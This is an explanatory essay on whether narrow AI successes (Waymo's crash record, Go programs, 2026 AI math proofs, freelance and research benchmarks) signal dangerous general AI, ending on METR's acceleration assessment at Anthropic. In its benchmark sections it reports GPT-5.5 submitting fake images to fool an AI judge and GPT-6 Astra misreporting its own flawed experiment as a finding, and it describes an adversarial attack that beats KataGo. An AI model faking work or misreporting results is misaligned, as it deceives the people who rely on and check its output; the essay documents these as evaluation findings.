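Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs level 4 taxis. In September 2026 it published figures for the 271.3 million miles its cars had covered without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June. They drove 50 million of those miles in the last three months of that period, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

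Waymo estimates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 841 fewer. We can work out both crash rates from those two numbers. If people would have been in *H* crashes and Waymo's cars were in *W*, then

*H* − *W* = 841 and *W* = 0.18 × *H*

so *H* is about 1,026 and *W* about 185. Dividing by 271.3 gives 3.78 injury crashes per million miles for people and 0.68 for Waymo. The rates Waymo publishes are 3.77 and 0.67, and the small differences come from rounding. An average driver would be in an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, and a Waymo car about every 1.5 million. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about 58 for people and 3 for Waymo.

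The gap was widest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. It was much narrower for rear-end crashes, at 88 against 169. A robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind, and Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. In June a speeding SUV in Scottsdale hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. When the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 serious Waymo crashes in 2025, the one most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably a mechanical failure, in which a wheel came off.

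The number of crashes can rise even as self-driving cars get safer, because more of the cars are on the road. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County, most of them minor, rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. The company's crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

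Waymo has to estimate how often people would have crashed, so its 82% depends on how it builds that benchmark:

1. Take police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. Count the vehicles in those crashes, not the crashes. If two human drivers hit each other, both were in a crash, and a Waymo car that hits a human driver should count in the same way.
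3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading.
4. Raise the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

The last step favors Waymo, though not by enough to explain the result. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

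The benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis make the streets safer, but judging whether a machine drives as well as a competent human may require a stricter one. Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower compared with theirs.

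Waymo also doesn't adjust the benchmark for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas in its figures gets much snow, so neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in snow. Waymo decides when the weather is too bad for its cars to operate. If they stay parked during a storm, human drivers' crashes in that storm still count towards the human rate.

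Some robotaxi crashes hurt nobody because the car has no driver and often no passengers. This can't explain most of the gap, because Waymo's cars were also in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organization, made its own comparison in July 2026 using the crash reports that companies must send to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that many of these reports describe events no ordinary driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. After removing duplicates and false reports, the researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have told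 the police about each of the 736 remaining crashes. They kept 22%, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Those cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same places was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Because the sample of crashes is small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo itself reported.

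Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven very little. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes, so the exception was probably due to the small sample. It is less clear why Waymo's cars had a larger share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did, since their radar and lidar (a laser sensor) don't need daylight.

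IIHS's analysis is independent, but it uses mileage data from Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that other major robotaxi companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. IIHS concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that the reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

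### How many miles it takes to show that few people will die

Injury crashes are common enough to compare after a few million miles, but deaths are much rarer. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone before we could be confident that they were no more deadly than human drivers. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a death and *C* is the confidence required, the number of miles is

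*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *R*, the probability of driving a mile without a death, is 0.9999999891. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least that reliable, they would have to drive *n* miles without a death, or about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's much larger fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026 at its recent pace.

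That total is enough only if nobody has died. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula that allows for deaths, and the table applies it at the same 95% confidence.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 5 | 965 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Waymo doesn't publish a rate for deaths because it considers its mileage too small to give a statistically significant result. Its figures imply about three crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed. If each had killed one person, the fleet would need 711 million miles for a significant result. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would reach that total around the autumn of 2028. A reduction as large as the one for injuries would probably be detectable by then.

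The calculation also has to count deaths the same way for people and machines. If the SUV driver in Scottsdale had died, the death would have counted among those in crashes involving Waymo cars, even though the Waymo car was standing still. The national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Comparing the two would make the robotaxis look worse than they are, so a fair test would use the rate at which human-driven vehicles are in fatal crashes, whoever causes them.

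Showing that a fatality rate is below the human rate is much easier than measuring it. Kalra and Paddock found that cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate near the human one to within 20%, and 96 people would die over that distance. At its present pace, Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far. Its software changes constantly, so by then most of the miles would have been driven by versions no longer in use. The same problem already affects the 271 million miles, which Waymo drove with many versions of its system.

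For a test in all conditions, the larger difficulty is that safe driving in one condition is little evidence of safe driving in another. After 275 million safe miles in Phoenix, a fleet would still need roughly as many on icy roads to show the same level of safety there. Companies therefore also rely on simulations, closed tracks and reconstructions of real crashes. Waymo's researchers simulated their system in fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests help, but simulations can only cover situations that somebody has thought of.

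### Failures that barely affect the crash rate

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime of driving, or its crash rates would be higher. This argument is good when applied to common hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but weak when applied to rare conditions. Suppose the cars drove 0.01% of their miles in a condition where their injury crash rate was 100 times that of people. That would add only about 0.04 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to people would fall from 82% to 81%.

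A failure that causes no collision doesn't affect the crash rate. Waymo robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025 and reported no collisions. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened an inquiry on November 6, 2026, into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. A human driver who had learned this rule probably wouldn't need a second correction.

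Another recall concerned road works. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported in June that Waymo's cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. People make this mistake too, but they make it individually, whereas thousands of cars with the same software share the same weakness and can also share the fix, if it works.

Snow is difficult mainly because it hides the road and blocks the sensors. In tests that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2022) described, every vehicle with ice on its sensors malfunctioned, though light falling snow caused no trouble. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) said that the company's cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was still developing and testing them for snow. By then they had driven tens of thousands of miles in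 snowy places, and the newest cars had heated, self-cleaning sensors. That distance is enough to find many faults, but an average driver in Waymo's cities would usually cover it without being in an injury crash.

Floods test a self-driving car's judgment more than its driving skill. Even a level 5 car is allowed to refuse to enter a flooded road, so it passes the test by recognizing the flood and stopping in time. A car that can't tell a puddle from a flood would either drive into deep water or stop for puddles and block the street when it rains.

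### The people who help from a distance

When a Waymo car can't interpret its surroundings, it can request information from a remote worker. Waymo says this was part of the design from the beginning and that an independent audit found the cars are still autonomous. The SAE standard supports that view because it allows for remote assistants at levels 4 and 5, who advise the car while it continues to drive.

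A car that needs advice to get past an obstacle hasn't shown that it can handle the obstacle. To compare machines with people, we would want to know how often the cars request help and what they would do if nobody answered. Stopping might be safe and would keep the crash rate low, but it wouldn't match a human driver who would find a way around.

Remote help also works best when the cars need it at different times. If each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help every ten hours, fewer than two workers will be busy on average. But if something confuses all the cars at once, 1,000 requests arrive together. This was a problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic lights went out over a large area. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but unlike human drivers, they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm, and the surge of requests left some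 of them waiting in the road.

### Tesla and the speed of improvement

Tesla has tried to reach many more roads by selling its Full Self-Driving software to ordinary car owners. In 2025 the owners still had to supervise it at all times, which made it level 2. Waymo's level 4 service was running in 11 US cities by July 2026, according to TechSpot. Neither system is level 5, because Tesla's works on most roads but needs supervision, and Waymo's works only in certain cities. We can't tell how Tesla's own taxis compare with Waymo's, because Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage.

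METR estimated how quickly Tesla's software was improving as part of a comparison of time horizons in different fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, drew on existing benchmarks instead of running new experiments:

| Field | Time horizon at 50% success, 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, math contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
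| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Estimated from how far it drove between interventions | About 20 months |

METR counted an hour of Tesla self-driving without the owner taking over as success at an hour-long task, and found that this time horizon doubled about 0.6 times a year. At that rate, the distance between interventions takes five years to grow eightfold, compared with one year for a software time horizon that doubles every four months.

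The comparison is rough. The Tesla data came from surveys and apps that owners chose to use, and owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo didn't publish the figures METR needed. The software and math results came from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work, while Tesla's came from real roads. Some of the difference between software and driving may therefore come from comparing benchmarks with real use.

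There are still good reasons to expect driving to improve more slowly. A car has to get it right the first time, within a fraction of a second, while a programmer can discard a failed attempt. Human drivers also set a very high standard. At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and assuming a constant rate, an average driver has a 99% chance of covering about 2,700 miles without an injury crash, which takes more than 100 hours at 25 miles per hour. A Waymo car has the same chance of covering about 15,000 miles. These figures can't be compared directly with METR's software horizons, because a crash is a much worse failure than a wrong answer in a software test, but they show how much reliability people expect on the road.

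### Whether cars have passed the test

Self-driving cars have partly passed this test. On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver, and two analyses with different methods agree on the size of the reduction. The evidence on deaths is promising but incomplete. IIHS noted in July that level 5 vehicles, which could drive wherever people can, do not yet exist, so Etzioni's warning sign has not appeared.

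Other kinds of AI could become dangerous without being able to drive. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its AI-research threshold, robotaxis were still under investigation for passing school buses.

Waymo's success is equally poor evidence that general AI is near. The project began at Google in 2009, took eleven years to offer driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, and has since expanded city by city. Its cars can only drive. A general-purpose model that learned to drive in an unfamiliar country after a few weeks of practice would be much stronger evidence, even if it drove worse than Waymo's cars at first.

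The difference between average and worst-case performance carries over to other AI systems. On the road, a condition that makes up 0.01% of miles stays rare because weather and traffic aren't arranged to cause crashes. But a criminal who finds a rare condition in which an AI system's safeguards fail can create it every time. For such a system, a record as good as Waymo's would be much less reassuring, and there are no police reports or mileage figures to check it against.

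## What superhuman results in narrow fields show

Programs surpassed people at single tasks long before Waymo's cars, and each time some people wondered whether general intelligence would soon follow. It didn't follow from success at chess or Go. The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to dismiss as a sign that it is coming, because the systems that produced them can also do many other things.

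### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, built chips specifically to generate and evaluate chess moves (*Deep Blue*, 2002). The machine examined 100 to 200 million positions a second and judged them by about 8,000 features of the board. All of this was specific to chess and would not have helped it play even checkers.

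AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. According to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), AlphaGo first learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, mastered Go, chess and shogi without using human games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

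AlphaGo's training method proved more useful than its skill at Go. A computer can easily check who has won a game, so the program could learn from millions of games without a person judging its play. AI companies now train language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers too. AlphaGo's victory was therefore a good clue to which tasks machines would master next.

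### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A machine can be far better than people on average and still fail badly in unfamiliar positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. That program loses to human amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played at superhuman settings.

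In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, a mistake that a competent human player would be unlikely to make. The Financial Times' *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* (2023) reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used the trick to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

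Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness. Some repairs stopped already known attacks, but all three failed against newly trained attackers.

| Repair | Share of games a new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Train the program on hand-made examples of the attack | 91% |
| Train it against one new attacker after another | 81% |
| Replace its neural network with a different type | 78% |

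Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The weakness had gone unnoticed because ordinary opponents almost never play this way, just as a rare road condition barely affects a robotaxi's crash rate.

KataGo's losses to a simple trick are mildly reassuring to anyone who fears a machine takeover, since they show that a machine far better than us at something can still be beaten. But the researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked until they found the trick, while people trying to stop a hostile AI might get only a few attempts.

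### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI solved several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the first of these results to May, when OpenAI announced its result on the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) covers the local smoothing conjecture, and Maier (2026) describes the matrix multiplication result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

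| Month | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture (1946): among *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? | Disproved: more pairs than Paul Erdős had conjectured |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | Solved |
| October | Local smoothing conjecture (1991), about how sharply waves can focus | Proved, which also settled two other central conjectures |
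| November | How fast can a computer multiply two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices (square tables of numbers)? | In about *n*^2.25 steps, and no fewer |
| November | Riemann hypothesis (1859), about prime numbers | Proved |

With the matrix result, doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by about 4.8 (2^2.25). The method taught in schools multiplies it by 8, and the best method known before 2026 multiplied it by about 5.2. Many researchers had expected the true figure to be 4.

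The Riemann hypothesis concerns numbers such as 7 and 13, which only 1 and themselves divide exactly. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *t*, roughly one number in ln *t* is prime, and adding up these proportions gives an estimate, li(*x*), of how many primes there are up to *x*. Up to a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so it is off by 130. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the hypothesis limits how far the estimate can stray. If *P*(*x*) is the true count, a 1976 result by Lowell Schoenfeld makes the limit exact:

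|*P*(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln *x* / (8π), for every *x* from 2,657 upwards

When *x* is a million, the limit is about 550. When *x* is a trillion, it is about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the 37.6 billion primes below *x*. A computer can check the limit for any particular *x* by counting primes, but only a proof covers every *x*.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. The proof is almost impossible for people to read. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

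Few people expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050 with AI's help. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The seven problems include the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the proof to a private company producing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is in the early stages of enrichment, so the comparison implies that most of the work on dangerous AI is done. The proof alone doesn't establish that. Williams traces the problem's symbolic importance partly to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which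 an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into a computer. But Bostrom's story is about a machine pursuing a harmless goal by disastrous means, and it doesn't imply that any machine able to find the proof could also convert the solar system.

Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that the ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. AI might then settle the hardest conjectures but still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

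### Why checkable work improves fastest

Mathematics and programming suit a training method called reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. With verifiable tasks, a simple version works like this:

1. Give the model a problem and have it write, say, 100 attempts at a solution.
2. Have a program mark each attempt 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.
3. Subtract the average mark from each attempt's mark.
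4. Adjust the model so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely.
5. Repeat with many other problems, and move to harder ones as the model improves.

If 5 of the 100 attempts succeed, the average mark is 0.05. Each success counts for +0.95 and each failure for −0.05, so the model learns mainly from its few successes. If every attempt fails, each counts for zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can sometimes solve, and an automatic marker lets them try many of them.

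Marking is much slower when a task has no automatic check. If a researcher needed half an hour to judge each of 100 proposed experiments, a single round of training on one problem would take 50 hours of the researcher's time. Some research decisions can't be marked for years.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are hard to check. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier data, which may have been too little to detect one.

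### Work that needs judgment

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR tested models in its November update on scoring philosophical arguments and designing new tests of AI, two kinds of work that are relevant to AI research and hard to mark automatically. The models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR's researchers scored the test designs and considered none of them useful, but METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That bar is presumably lower than the one a design would have to meet before METR used it.

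METR (2026) had seen a similar weakness in June, when it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a set of 38 very hard software tasks. The model completed some that no public model tested by METR had completed. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but a person would still have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about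 the models.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

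A model can improve a great deal on such a test before it completes a single task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. If that chance is 65%, the model would almost never meet all 20. It would meet them all 2% of the time if the chance is 82%, 36% of the time if it is 95%, and 82% of the time if it is 99%. A model can therefore go a long time without producing acceptable work and then quickly start to produce it. Epoch had already removed one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

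The Remote Labor Index measures acceptable work directly. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

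| Date | Best result | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the improvement by July came from better software around the model. A second AI acted as a demanding client, inspected the work and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 a project, against $50 for the others, because it cost more to run. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but would still have scored 14.6% if the other 22 had counted as failures. The November figure comes from Anthropic, which also reported about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best result is well ahead of those of other leading models.

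The index also shows why developers can't simply use AI to mark work that needs judgment. An AI judge overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its design, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape. Training an AI to satisfy a judge that missed such fakes would reward it for producing better ones.

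### A missing ability or a delay

Some people think these models' uneven abilities show that they lack general intelligence. They can point to Astra, which misread its own failed experiment when a capable researcher would have asked why a fifth of the runs were empty. Others think the same abilities are spreading to work that needs judgment, but arriving later because such work is harder to train on. If a general ability is missing, judgment should improve little as the models advance in mathematics, whereas if judgment is only delayed, it should improve too.

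The Remote Labor Index favors a delay, because the best score on its projects, which people must assess, rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Epoch's scores and METR's ratings of test designs also rose, though they cover fewer models. Companies may have trained their models on similar freelance work, in which case the improvement would be less general than it looks.

*TasteVal* is a closer test because it measures judgment by results instead of asking people's opinions. The model chooses experiments for one of eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. A separate AI, the same for every participant, writes the code and runs each experiment. The model then interprets the result and picks the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one computer chip or 120 hours overall. At least two of 24 experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best of those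 attempts became the human standard.

The main score compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

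This suggests that models have at least some judgment. However, the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. So models have become much faster at reaching the level of a good expert, while their lead over that level has grown more slowly. Models also make mistakes that the best experts avoid. Those experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

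Jaffe and Sherburn, who created the test, found no invented ideas among 540 of the models' final submissions, which all used or adapted published methods. This doesn't clearly show a limit on the models, because the experts didn't invent anything either. They mostly combined existing methods, as the better models did.

A computer can score every TasteVal problem, so the results may not carry over to messier work. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, and Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. If scores double every three months, a drop of about half is equivalent to a delay of about three months. That estimate is rough, because the drop was not statistically significant and the experts had been able to see the scoring. Still, it suggests that losing a clear score slows models down without making them useless.

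The strongest evidence for a missing ability comes from choosing which problems are worth solving, a task that TasteVal leaves out. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), models had to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, asked models for proposals based on the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but were far behind on concrete approaches.

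The last two tests use human choices as the correct answer, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points for it. A proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 might still have been excellent. The tests also provide little evidence of a trend, which is needed to tell a permanent limit from a delay. On present evidence, a delay is the better explanation for work that people can judge within days or weeks. It is unclear whether this is also true of choosing which problems to work on, where even people may wait years to learn whether they chose well.

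### How to weigh a new result

Five questions help to decide how much concern the next superhuman result should cause:

1. Did people build the system for this task? If they did, as with Deep Blue, the result is weak evidence about anything else.
2. Who framed the problem? A system that finds its own problem and a way to approach it has done more of the work than one that receives both.
3. Can a computer check the results? If so, the skill may have come from training on millions of marked attempts, and may not extend to tasks that nobody can mark.
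4. Did the system's other abilities rise as well? This is the most direct evidence that progress is general.
5. Is the skill itself dangerous?

The table applies them to five results.

| Result | Built for the task? | Who framed the problem? | Automatic check? | Did other abilities rise? | Dangerous skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue at chess | Yes | Its engineers | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaGo at Go | Yes | Its engineers | Yes | No, though the method was reusable | No |
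| Waymo's driving | Yes | Its engineers | Partly | No | Little |
| Riemann hypothesis | No | Riemann posed it, and Alpöge guided the search | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| Fable 5.2 on freelance projects | No | Clients | No | Yes | Mostly not |

Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof makes it weaker evidence that AI can do research independently. By his account, he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the search. The papers OpenAI posted in October involved less guidance, though people still chose the problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

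The evidence that other abilities rose is stronger. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most systems built for that purpose. But abilities don't rise exactly together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's measure of mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on its measure of software engineering, 164 to 167.

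Judged by these questions, the Riemann proof should concern us much more than any board game victory, though less than Yudkowsky's uranium comparison implies. The freelance results, though less impressive, may deserve more attention than the proof because they show progress on varied work that a computer can't mark.

A dangerous skill is just as dangerous even if the answers to the first four questions are reassuring. If people built a program only to break into computers, chose its targets and automatically checked whether it succeeded, it would look as narrow as Deep Blue but could still shut down a hospital.

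## Whether a warning sign would leave time to respond

A worrying result is a useful warning only if people see it while they can still act on the danger. Oren Etzioni assumed that once one of his "canaries", or warning signs, appeared, we would have "ample time" to design off-switches and set limits on AI. Everyone who prefers to wait for a sign makes a similar assumption. It fails if AI improves very quickly after the sign appears, if people recognize the sign too late, or if they recognize it and do little.

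### How fast progress is speeding up

The best evidence about speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the ability most likely to start an intelligence explosion. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees. They also studied staffing, computing power, employee surveys and the test scores of released and unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

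The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had climbed this index since October 2025 with how fast they climbed it between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Calculation | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
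| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers, not just Anthropic | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Either way, the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence about work that needs judgment.

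METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, wasn't the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to a different use of computers. Researchers also need them to run experiments, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more. One model he uses makes progress in AI software proportional to

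(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research labor and compute both double, progress doubles, but labor accounts for only 55% of the acceleration. Some of the extra labor may come from hiring rather than AI, so Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half. This matters for slowing progress because people decide how many computers to buy, and he thinks his result favors rules that limit research compute.

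Outsiders can't settle the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

The public would also have had trouble noticing the acceleration without METR. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. That explanation no longer fits when unreleased models are included. A warning sign of this kind appears first inside a company, and others see it when the company chooses to disclose it.

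### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's own announcement shows how difficult timing is even for the people with the data. Under its policy, a doubling in the pace of progress counts towards the AI-research threshold whether the company observes it or only expects it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the company's account changed over about two weeks of filings for its stock market listing:

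- On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already occurred in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
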